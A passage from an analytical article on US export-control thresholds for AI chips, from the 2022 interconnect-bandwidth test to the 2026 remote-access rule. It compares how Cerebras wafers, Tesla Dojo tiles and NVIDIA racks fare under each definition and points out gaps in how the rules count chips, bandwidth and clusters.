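| Cerebras WSE-2 | 7,500 × 16 = 120,000 | 2 × 150 = 300 | Probably not |

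The results for the Dojo and Cerebras parts are interpretations of the entry, not BIS decisions. Blackwell did not exist in 2022, so its row shows how the old test would have treated it.

The A100 is almost exactly at both thresholds. Its score is 4% above the threshold, and its NVLink bandwidth alone is 600 GB/s. The government surely chose the thresholds to match it. Wilson Sonsini notes that the government had sent NVIDIA and AMD notices about exports to China in late August 2022. NVIDIA told investors that its notice covered the A100, the H100, and any future chip with peak performance and chip-to-chip bandwidth both at least roughly equal to the A100's.

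The bandwidth condition usefully excluded chips that nobody would buy to build a large cluster. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in the same month, scores about 5,285. It has no NVLink, and its PCIe link carries only 64 GB/s, so the entry did not cover it.

For the Tesla parts, the choice between die and tile made no difference, because both exceed both limits. But the D1 exceeds the computing threshold by only about 20%. If Tesla had split the same silicon into dies half the size, each would have scored about 2,900 and fallen outside the rule when sold separately.

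The companion entry for computers, 4A090, covered those containing at least one chip that exceeded both limits. It would have covered an NVL72 tray and the whole rack, but not a server with eight A800s, even though that server's combined score was almost 40,000.

Chips that fell outside 3A090 could still fall under a lower entry, 3A991.p, which covered any chip that reached either eight trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s. The A800, H800 and WSE-2 all qualify easily. But BIS controlled this entry for anti-terrorism reasons, which in 2022 meant that exports to Iran, Syria or North Korea needed a licence. Exports to China needed one only if another rule applied, for instance because the chips were going into a supercomputer.

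### Why the wafer slips under the line

The WSE-2 has 25 times the computing score that 3A090 required. The machine that houses it, the CS-2, has the same Ethernet ports as the CS-3, which carry a combined 300 GB/s in both directions, half the limit. The WSE-2 could still exceed the limit if the wafer's own connections run at more than twice the speed of the ports.

Cerebras's figure for the bandwidth between cores is about 90,000 times the bandwidth of the wafer's ports, though the ratio would be far lower if only traffic between dies counted.

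Cutting the wafer up would not have brought it under the rule either. Each of the 84 dies would score only about 1,430. Its links would be fast enough: the dies are roughly 100 cores wide, and each core on an edge can send and receive 4 bytes per cycle at 1.1 billion cycles per second. That gives

100 × 2 × 4 × 1.1 billion ≈ 880 GB/s

per edge, or about 3,500 GB/s for a die with four neighbours.

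| WSE-2 silicon counted as | Computing score | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Over both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die | 1,430 | 3,500 | No, too little computing power |
| A block of two by two dies | 5,700 | 7,000 | Yes |
| The whole wafer | 120,000 | 300 | No, too little bandwidth |

The rule would not have controlled this silicon as single dies or as a whole wafer, but it would have controlled a piece of intermediate size. This is because it applied only to units with both high computing power and high bandwidth. Computing power grows with the size of the unit, but external bandwidth drops sharply once all the fast links are inside it.

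A manufacturer of ordinary chips could have exploited this without building a wafer. It could have bonded five H100 dies to one substrate, joined them at full speed inside the package and given each only 100 GB/s of external bandwidth. The package would have had a score of about 79,000 and 500 GB/s of external bandwidth, and 3A090 would not have covered it. It would have been awkward to use in a very large cluster, which may be why the drafters were content to limit external links, but it would still have been powerful on its own.

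### The A800 and H800

NVIDIA took the simpler route of slowing the links. By November 2022 it was selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it confirmed the H800, an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both kept the full 16-bit rate of the original chips, though the H800 lost most of its 64-bit performance, which AI training hardly uses. NVIDIA said that buyers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit, which addresses the rule's "programmable to have" wording.

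Oddly, BIS blocked the A100 but allowed the H800, which has more than three times the computing score. With one more 50 GB/s NVLink connection, the H800 would still have been under the 600 GB/s limit, at 578 GB/s.

Industry experts told Reuters in May 2023 that the H800, with its slower links, would probably take 10% to 30% longer than NVIDIA's fastest chips on some AI tasks, and that some costs could double. Cutting NVLink from 900 to 400 GB/s makes each transfer take 2.25 times as long. If an H100 spends a share *f* of each training step waiting for NVLink, the H800's step takes 1 + 1.25*f* times as long. The forecast slowdown of 10% to 30% therefore implies that the H100 waits for 8% to 24% of each step. That seems reasonable for a model divided among eight GPUs, and careful programmers can avoid much of the wait by computing while data move.

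Tencent, the Chinese internet company, expected H800 systems to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, according to the same Reuters report. Chinese buyers cared about how the H800 compared with the hardware they already had.

The best-known example is DeepSeek, which trained DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it developed R1, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.79 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days. The company's technical report on V3 describes setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to manage communication. Some of that work would have helped on H100s too, and DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s. How much the slower links hampered training therefore remains uncertain, though they plainly didn't make it impractical.

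The limit also did not apply to the scale-out network. An H800 could use the same 100 GB/s InfiniBand connection as an H100, so traffic between servers, including the gradients combined in data-parallel training, moved at full speed. The ratio of NVLink to InfiniBand bandwidth was nine on the H100 and four on the H800.

The 600 GB/s limit was far too high to obstruct training by itself. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a whole group of processors training DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 260 GB/s, less than half of what 3A090 allowed a single chip. The A800 and H800 are therefore weak evidence against bandwidth caps in general. They are much better evidence against using link speed to distinguish good training chips from bad ones, because a manufacturer can lower the link speed and sell nearly the same product.

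### How BIS dropped the test

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its revision on 17 October 2023. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), states that the new rule removes "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter for identifying restricted chips. It briefly attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security.

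According to its 2023 rule, BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled chips. The description fits the A800 and H800. BIS removed the bandwidth condition, kept 4,800 as a threshold for computing power and added a measure of performance density. The A800, which scored 4,992, and the H800, which scored 15,832, therefore both came under control. NVIDIA told investors that the government had applied the new licence requirement to both chips from 23 October, ahead of the general start date of 17 November.

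BIS also wanted a simpler rule. One commenter pointed out that programmable chips have no inherent communication or calculation capability, which makes any theoretical rating hard to calculate. BIS and its technical advisory committee considered writing a practitioner's guide, as the agency had done for adjusted peak performance in 2006, but decided that changing the text of 3A090 would work better.

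However, the 2023 document contradicts itself on whether the revised entry keeps the transfer-rate parameter. Another commenter had asked BIS to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" and explain how to calculate it. BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" (an ECCN is an entry number on the control list) and that new technical notes would make it clearer. But eleven pages later, the document describes the revised entry with thresholds that use only total processing performance and performance density. The most likely explanation is that BIS drafted the reply before it decided to remove the parameter and never corrected it. An exporter would have to follow the entry, since a reply to a comment does not change the control list.

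The bandwidth measure remained in the lower-tier entry, 3A991.p. BIS changed only a technical note there, so 150 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips was still enough to put a chip in that entry.

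## US chip rules since October 2023: performance per chip, and the return of bandwidth

The revised entry 3A090 dropped the 600 GB/s condition and rated a chip only by its computing power and its computing power per unit of chip area. Exporters have had to use those two measures since November 2023, and every machine in the earlier sections is controlled under them. Bandwidth returned to the rules in 2025, mostly as a measure of how fast a chip can read its memory.

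### The thresholds

The entry has two tiers, which the text printed in the Federal Register (2025) sets out as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| Anything else | | Not covered |

BIS described the upper tier as the most powerful data-centre chips. The lower tier covers weaker chips that a buyer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems.

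BIS did not explain how it chose 5.92, but that is the density of a chip that just reaches a TPP of 4,800 on 811 mm² of silicon, which is close to the largest die a lithography machine can print. A TPP limit alone would have let a buyer replace this chip with three 270 mm² chips, each with a TPP of 1,600, but the density test covers those too.

The performance-density test does not apply to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 1,600. A die as dense as the H100 could stay under that figure if it were no larger than about 82 mm². Ten such dies would match one H100, but the buyer would have to connect ten separate packages. If a manufacturer bonded the dies to a common substrate to avoid this, they would count as a single integrated circuit with a TPP of almost 16,000.

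The entry leaves out chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. It covers chips of this kind at 4,800 or above, but the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception lets exporters send them to China after notifying BIS, which has 25 days to object. The 2022 rule did not cover NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card because of its slow links, but the card now falls in the upper tier with a TPP of about 5,285.

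### The three machines under the new tests

All rates in the table are dense, and the two NVIDIA parts from the NVL72 racks are each assumed to have two 800 mm² dies. The H20, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA slowed down for Chinese customers, can perform 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits.

| Part | TPP | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-2 | 120,000 | 2.6 | 3A090.a |
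| Cerebras WSE-3 | 250,000 | 5.4 | 3A090.a |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 500,000 | 10.8 | 3A090.a |
| Tesla D1 die | 5,792 | 9.0 | 3A090.a |
| Dojo tile | 144,800 | 9.0 | 3A090.a |
| Blackwell GPU | 40,000 | 25 | 3A090.a |
| Rubin GPU | 140,000 | 88 | 3A090.a |
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered |

The classifications follow from the wording of the entry, and no official ruling on the Cerebras or Tesla parts is public.

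Cerebras's WSE-2 probably fell outside the 2022 rule, but it is now covered whatever the speed of its links. The first two Cerebras wafers are covered only because of their TPP, since their performance densities are below 5.92.

The wafer's performance density is low partly because memory takes up about half of its area. The H100 keeps most of its memory on separate dies, which don't count towards the applicable area because they aren't logic dies. If Cerebras also moved its memory onto separate dies, the wafer's density would roughly double with no increase in operations per second.

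Cutting a chip into smaller pieces does less to avoid the controls than it did in 2022. Half a D1 would have a TPP of about 2,900, which was low enough to escape the old rule, but its density of 9.0 would put it in the upper tier today. Tesla would have to cut the die into quarters to get each piece under 1,600. A single die from a WSE-3 would have a TPP of about 2,980 and a density of 5.4, which would put it in the lower tier. Under Cerebras's sparse rating, its TPP would be nearly 24,000 and it would be in the upper tier, so the requirement to use dense figures would change the die's tier but not the wafer's.

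The factory that makes a chip may not know its TPP. Since January 2025, chip manufacturers and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. One way to overcome this presumption is for an approved or authorised designer to supply a datasheet that shows otherwise. Another is for the manufacturer, or an approved packaging company, to certify that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Manufacturers estimate this figure from die area and the transistor density of the process, adding up all the dies in the package, so dividing a design into small dies that are later packaged together doesn't lower the count. A single D1 die has about 50 billion transistors, so neither it nor the tile could be certified this way.

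The November 2026 rule kept the presumption but narrowed the ways around it. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects some designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

### A computer that contains one controlled chip

Entry 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain a chip over the 3A090 limits. Both a server with a single H100 and a Vera Rubin NVL72 meet that description.

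| Machine | Controlled chips | Combined TPP | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with one H100 | 1 | 15,832 | 4A090 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 1 | 250,000 | 4A090 |
| Cerebras CS-4 rack | 3 | 1,500,000 | 4A090 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 10,080,000 | 4A090 |

One commenter thought 4A090 was too broad because it controls a whole computer on the basis of one chip. The commenter compared it to the "see through" rule in US arms regulations, under which a controlled part keeps its status inside a larger product, and asked for an exemption unless the exporter had installed the chip to evade a licence.

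BIS refused, mainly to stop exporters from hiding controlled chips inside larger products. It also denied that this was a see-through rule, arguing that the computer gets its own classification because adding the chip changes the technical characteristics that determine its entry. It said the approach was not new, since an exporter already had to rate a computer's processor to calculate its adjusted peak performance. That comparison is weak, because the older formula added processors together and 4A090 does not.

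BIS limited the entry to general-purpose computers. It gave DNA sequencers and network security appliances as examples of products the entry doesn't cover, and told exporters to classify such products without regard to any 3A090 chip inside. The entry doesn't cover routers and switches either. Cerebras's CS-3 is a programmable computer in its own housing, so on a plain reading the exemption doesn't apply to it.

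BIS also treats inserting a card into a slot as "development" or "production" if the card takes a computer over the limit. An NVL72 is likewise assembled from parts. Each of its 18 compute trays contains controlled GPUs and falls under 4A090 by itself. The nine switch trays and the cable backplane contain no GPUs, so on a plain reading 4A090 doesn't apply to them when an exporter ships them alone, although they connect the 72 GPUs into one scale-up domain. A buyer who already had the GPUs would want to import those parts.

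Classifying computers by their chips had at least one unintended effect. Ordinary high-performance computers in entry 4A003 need a licence for every country except Canada. In 2023 BIS created a separate paragraph for those that also contained a controlled AI chip and subjected them only to the AI-chip restrictions, which covered fewer countries. As a result, adding a controlled chip to such a computer made it easier to export to much of the world. BIS corrected this in April 2024 by restoring the older restrictions.

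### What classification leaves out

The entry determines whether an exporter needs a licence, but it does not limit the number of units, so it does not cap the total computing power a buyer may receive. Officials can consider that total when they review a licence application, which states the quantity and value of the shipment.

The number of units can be a crude measure of what a notification covers. The April 2024 rule lets one notification cover several shipments of the same item to the same end user, provided the total number and dollar value stay within the amounts stated. Counting units works well enough for H20-class chips, but for machines the count depends on what the exporter calls a unit. One CS-3 and one server with a single H100 are both one computer with one controlled chip, yet their TPPs differ by a factor of 16. Dollar value is probably the better measure, as prices roughly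 follow computing power.

BIS has TPP figures because the same rule requires notifications to include TPP and performance density. BIS says the law requires it to withhold certain categories of licensing information unless release is in the national interest, so there is no public count of the wafers, racks or GPUs it has licensed, and outsiders can't add up their TPP.

### Cerebras and the Gulf

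In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to dozens of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through intermediaries. Applications to export to these countries generally had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

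This affected Cerebras more than most chip companies because its largest customer, the technology group G42, was in Abu Dhabi. In its September 2024 prospectus for a planned share sale, Cerebras reported that G42 had accounted for 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. It warned investors that sales of its machines to the Emirates depended on US export licences. The first supercomputers that Cerebras built for G42, called Condor Galaxy, were in the United States, so G42 could use them without Cerebras having to export them.

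In a second US review, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States examined G42's purchase of Cerebras shares. The review ended in March 2025, and Cerebras withdrew its planned initial public offering that October.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 Blackwell chips. Setting the quantity as an equivalent is unusual, and it allows for chips of different sizes. If the department compares chips by TPP, each company's allowance is about 1.4 billion TPP, enough for 5,600 WSE-3 wafers or 2,800 of the Turbo version. If the authorisation had been for 35,000 chips of any kind, a buyer could have bought 35,000 wafers and received more than six times as much computing power.

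As of December 2026, Cerebras still needs a licence to ship to the Gulf. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 but that was never enforced. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule restored the earlier requirement for the Gulf and similar destinations. The rule also extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of chips being diverted from there, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. The same terms apply to NVIDIA's racks.

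### The H20 letter

NVIDIA designed the H20 around the 2023 thresholds. The chip has a TPP of 2,368, and chips between 1,600 and 2,400 are covered only if their performance density is at least 3.2. The H20's is 2.9.

But computing power was no longer the best measure of what Chinese buyers wanted. Although the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, it has more memory bandwidth (4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 GB/s) and the same 900 GB/s of NVLink. Generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so the H20 could compete with the H100 on that work.

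In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to NVIDIA's filing to investors. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

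BIS made this change by letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a company without amending the control list. The text of 3A090 did not change, so anyone who read only the published thresholds would have concluded that the H20 needed no licence.

The letter counted memory bandwidth, which the 2022 rule had deliberately left out. It also made bandwidth alone enough to control a chip, whereas the 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it exceeded both the performance and interconnect bandwidth limits. Because exceeding either the memory or the interconnect bandwidth limit is now enough, and the TPP limit still applies separately, a manufacturer has to lower all three figures to avoid the controls.

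3A090 had gained a limit on memory a few months before the letter. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors, if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre of package. Each stack in an H200 supplies about 800 GB/s from roughly 120 mm², more than three times the limit. The paragraph applies to memory shipped separately, and excludes stacks in the same package as a chip whose main function is processing.

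Members of Congress then tried to write bandwidth into law. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, would have made chipmakers serve US customers before exporting advanced chips to China. Its definition of an advanced chip included memory and interconnect bandwidth as well as TPP, so that it would cover chips like the H20. Congress left the provision out of the final bill that December.

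### The January 2026 rule for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put a bandwidth figure back into the published regulations. It did not change which chips need a licence. It changed how officials review applications for China and Macau, from a presumption of denial to a case-by-case decision, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. (DRAM is the ordinary kind of working memory, and includes the stacks beside a GPU.)

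BIS names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples in the rule. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so BIS appears to have set the thresholds just above that chip's specifications.

Only exports from the United States qualify, and only for chips already on sale there when the rule came out. An exporter must also certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any order from a US customer or divert factory capacity from chips for US users
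- the total TPP of the model shipped to China and Macau will be at most half the total TPP of that model shipped to US customers
- the buyer has procedures to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely.

The second condition adds up computing power over many shipments, which 3A090 and 4A090 never do, but it counts each product separately. The limit for each product rises with its US sales, and the condition does not cap the total computing power a Chinese buyer can accumulate across several products.

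Before export, every shipment must go to an independent laboratory in the United States, which must confirm that the chips' TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. BIS thus again requires someone to measure interconnect bandwidth, a little over two years after removing it from 3A090, but sets no limit on it. A chip with 16,000 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth would satisfy the same certification as one with 500 GB/s, although officials could still consider the figure when deciding on the application.

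The definition of interconnect bandwidth, like the old test, adds up both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, but it expressly excludes traffic to other chips in the same package. Under the 2022 rule, whether that traffic counted depended on the legal meaning of "integrated circuit". Under the new definition, the links between the D1 dies in a Dojo tile would not count if the tile is treated as one package.

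### What a DRAM limit records for a wafer

A Cerebras wafer contains no DRAM. Its cores read their SRAM at 21 PB/s, over 3,200 times the new limit, but the limit covers only DRAM bandwidth. The D1 chips in a Dojo tile also keep their data in SRAM, so the tile has no bandwidth that counts either.

| Part | TPP (must be below 21,000) | DRAM bandwidth in GB/s (must be below 6,500) | Within both limits? |
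|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| Blackwell GPU | 40,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Tesla D1 die | 5,792 | 0 | Yes |
| Dojo tile | 144,800 | 0 | No |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 250,000 | 0 | No |
| Seven WSE-3 dies, uncut | 20,800 | 0 | Yes |

The last row is hypothetical. Cerebras sells no such part, and a new one would fail the requirement that the chip was already on sale in the United States. But the row shows that the DRAM figure leaves out SRAM bandwidth. A piece of wafer with seven dies would pass both tests with about 3.7 GB of SRAM and 1,750,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than 360 times the bandwidth of an H200.

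In practice the gap is narrower than the bandwidth suggests. One piece would have too little memory to hold a useful language model, and a buyer would need to link hundreds of them to run a large one. DRAM is valuable for its capacity, and SRAM offers very little. Still, BIS apparently meant to limit memory bandwidth, and the complete wafer is excluded only because its TPP is 12 times too high.

The definitions are more careful about memory outside the wafer. In applications to export to China, Cerebras could no longer exclude traffic to its external MemoryX unit by arguing that it is memory traffic. All traffic between a chip and DRAM, wherever the DRAM is, must be counted as DRAM bandwidth unless the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. MemoryX traffic would be far below the DRAM limit, though, at 300 GB/s in both directions.

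That choice of categories weakens the rule for more conventional chips, because only DRAM bandwidth has a ceiling. Suppose a designer gave a GPU 4,800 GB/s of stacked memory in its package and connected it to another 4,000 GB/s of DRAM in a neighbouring box. The chip would be within the limit at 4,800 GB/s if the remote memory counted as interconnect, but over it at 8,800 GB/s if that memory counted as DRAM. The laboratory would report the high interconnect figure, and BIS could refuse the licence because of it, but the published test would not require a refusal.

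The DRAM limit would start to matter for Cerebras with the CS-6, because the bandwidth of the memory chips it plans to stack on the wafer would count in full.

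## Thresholds that count a whole cluster or data centre

Under 3A090 and 4A090, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the individual chip, however many chips the buyer joins together. Since October 2022, US officials have also written five definitions that add chips up. Depending on the definition, the total covers a volume of space, a network, a country's imports or the part of a data centre that certain customers can use.

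### Computing power per cubic foot

The October 2022 rule defined a supercomputer as a computing "system" that can reach 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, "within a 41,600 ft³ or smaller envelope". Exporters needed a licence to send chips or computers to China if they knew they would go into such a machine. This requirement also applied to chips below the 3A090 thresholds, including the A800.

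The volume is about 1,180 cubic metres. A note to the definition equates it with 6,400 square feet of floor (about 600 m²) filled with racks 6.5 feet high. That area holds 400 racks, each four feet square.

Cerebras rates its wafers at 16 bits, so the Cerebras rows in this table assume that a wafer does half as many operations per second at 32 bits. The true figure is probably lower.

| Machine | 32-bit rate (petaflops) | Machines needed to reach 200 petaflops |
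|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 0.54 | 374 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 6.5 | 31 |
| Dojo cabinet of 12 tiles | 6.6 | 31 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | at most 7.8 | 26 or more |
| Cerebras CS-4 rack | at most 47 | 5 or more |

The 64-bit test gives the same result for the NVL72, because both the threshold and the rack's speed are half their 32-bit values. Comparing speeds at 32 bits favours the Dojo cabinet, which matches the NVIDIA rack in the table but has only 60% of the rack's speed at 16 bits, the format more relevant to AI training.

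The definition has no test of how fast the processors can communicate. Volume stands in for it, since processors that share a room can use short, fast cables. This was a reasonable proxy when fast links ran all over the room, but an NVL72 keeps its fastest traffic inside the rack. Suppose an operator gives every GB200 rack 20 m² of floor. Any 600 m² patch then holds about 30 racks, which is one too few. The operator could fill a hall of any size this way, at the cost of longer optical cables between the racks, and the 72 GPUs in each rack would work together exactly as before. (The definition doesn't give the envelope a shape, so BIS could try to draw one that takes in more racks.)

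The threshold is also high for AI work. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. At the H100's 32-bit rate of 67 trillion operations per second each, these would total 137 petaflops, well below the supercomputer threshold even if they were all in one room.

### Computing power joined by a fast network

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any large computing cluster they acquired, including its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order covered machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and that had a combined theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

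"Transitively" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even without a direct connection. The order did not specify a number format for the 10²⁰ operations, although a cluster's count depends heavily on the format.

| Machine | Number format | Rate (petaflops) | Machines needed to reach 10²⁰ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 16-bit, dense | 180 | 556 |
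| GB200 NVL72 | 4-bit, dense | 720 | 139 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 16-bit, dense | 288 | 348 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 4-bit, dense | 2,520 | 40 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 16-bit, dense | 15.6 | about 6,400 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 16-bit, sparse | 125 | 800 |
| Cerebras CS-4 rack | 16-bit, dense | 94 | about 1,070 |
| Cerebras CS-4 rack | 16-bit, sparse | 750 | 134 |

The order referred to training, and developers mostly use 4-bit formats to run finished models, so the 4-bit rows are hard to defend. But the order also used the words "theoretical maximum", and a cautious lawyer might have used the highest rate on the datasheet.

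In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule. It kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations but specified "without sparsity", which would have removed the two sparse rows from the table. It also raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre, so buildings on one campus, or sites in different cities, would have counted as a single cluster if fast enough links joined them. BIS expected the reporting thresholds for clusters and AI models to cover no more than 15 companies. BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

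Neither text defined "data center networking" or "machine", which could matter for an NVL72. Each compute tray is a complete server, so on a plain reading each tray is a machine and NVLink is a network between machines. NVIDIA would call the whole rack one unit, which would put NVLink inside the machine.

Whether NVLink counts makes no difference in an ordinary cluster. The first GB200 racks connected each GPU to the scale-out network at 400 Gbit/s, so every rack was part of the cluster either way. It would matter only if the links between scale-up domains were too slow to count and a single domain reached 10²⁰ operations per second. No announced system comes close to that. Huawei's planned Atlas 960, with 15,488 chips, would do about 0.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

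The more serious gap is that neither text specified where to measure the network speed. An operator could, for example, connect Blackwell racks with only 50 Gbit/s per GPU.

| Where the speed is measured | Speed (Gbit/s) | Over 100 (2023 order)? | Over 300 (2024 proposal)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to one GPU | 50 | No | No |
| All links to a compute tray | 200 | Yes | No |
| All links to a rack | 3,600 | Yes | Yes |

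If the figure applied to a single link, the operator could own thousands of racks and report nothing. Those racks could still be used for training. Each could send 450 GB/s over its slow links, so the 1.34 TB of gradients from one training step of DeepSeek-R1 would take about three seconds to leave the rack. An NVL72 keeps the activations that pass between its 72 GPUs many times per step on its backplane. With H100 servers on the same 50 Gbit/s links, 72 GPUs would span nine servers, and those activations would have to use the slow network too. The speed limit would therefore slow a cluster of racks much less than a cluster of servers.

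The same problem arises with an existing product, the CS-3. Each of its twelve Ethernet ports runs at 100 Gbit/s, and the order required "over" 100. A building full of CS-3s would therefore not have been a cluster if speed were measured per port, but it would have met both speed tests if speed were measured per machine, at 1,200 Gbit/s. The drafters surely meant to include it, but the order's wording allows either reading.

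Traffic between the dies of a wafer is easier to classify. The wires never leave the chip, so nobody would call them data centre networking, and the wafer's computing power counts in full however the wires are classified.

### Computing power shipped to a country

The next attempt was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS argued that training the most advanced models takes large clusters, and that developers planned to build clusters many times larger than existing ones by the end of the decade. It wanted those clusters to be in places where theft or diversion of the chips was unlikely.

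BIS did not define a cluster, though. The rule required a licence for shipments to every country and then relaxed the requirement according to how much TPP had already gone to a country, a buyer or a company:

- Most countries outside a group of 18 close allies and the arms-embargoed states could each receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027.
- One buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.
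- A trusted data-centre operator based in the United States or an allied country could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside that group.

The table gives the largest number of complete machines that would have stayed within the first two limits. The TPP figures use the 4-bit rate for Rubin and the dense 16-bit rate for Cerebras.

| Machine | TPP | One country, 2025 to 2027 | One buyer, per year |
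|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 2,880,000 | 274 | 9 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 10,080,000 | 78 | 2 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 250,000 | 3,160 | 107 |
| Cerebras CS-4 rack | 1,500,000 | 526 | 17 |

The country limit was almost the same as the cluster reporting threshold in Biden's order. At 8 bits, 790 million TPP is 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so a country's three-year allocation was about enough for one cluster that a US company would have had to report. BIS may not have intended the match.

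A count of this kind works equally well for wafers, tiles and racks, since nobody has to decide where one machine ends. However, it can't distinguish one cluster from many small ones. The annual allowance for each buyer also did not count against the country's total, so thirty buyers in the same country could together have imported more in a year than the country's whole allocation. The rule would have counted them separately even if they later linked their data centres.

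Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the rule in November 2026.

### Computing power that Chinese companies can rent

None of these rules covered rented computing power. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

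BIS ended much of that freedom with the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new § 744.24 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power, meaning more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, mainly China. The section covers the chips in 3A090, except separately shipped memory, and the computers in 4A090.

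The rule calls these goods advanced "Super Intelligence" or "SI" items. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote that Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new term refers to the same chips as before and does not narrow the rule to more capable systems.

| Machine | TPP | Machines needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
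|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 95 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2,880,000 | 5 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 10,080,000 | 2 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 250,000 | 49 |
| Cerebras CS-4 rack | 1,500,000 | 9 |

The threshold is much lower than the earlier ones: 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits is 800 million TPP, about 67 times as high. A single rack of NVIDIA's future Kyber NVL144 could exceed it, because the rack would have a TPP of about 20 million even if its 144 packages were no faster than Rubin.

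The rule still allows serious training, since a customer could rent 757 H100s and stay under the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so 757 chips could do the same run in about five months instead of two. This assumes the smaller group works as efficiently as the larger one, which is likely if the model fits.

Customers who train in 16-bit formats get less out of the allowance if they rent newer chips. Only 85 Rubin GPUs fit under the threshold, because BIS rates them by their 4-bit speed. At 16 bits, those 85 are about as fast as 340 H100s. Filling the allowance with H100s instead would give more than twice as much usable computing power, though Rubin's better links and memory would make up for some of the difference.

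### What makes two data centres "linked"

The 12,000,000 TPP can be at one site or spread across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if a network lets them pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. The firm mentions no minimum connection speed or maximum distance between sites.

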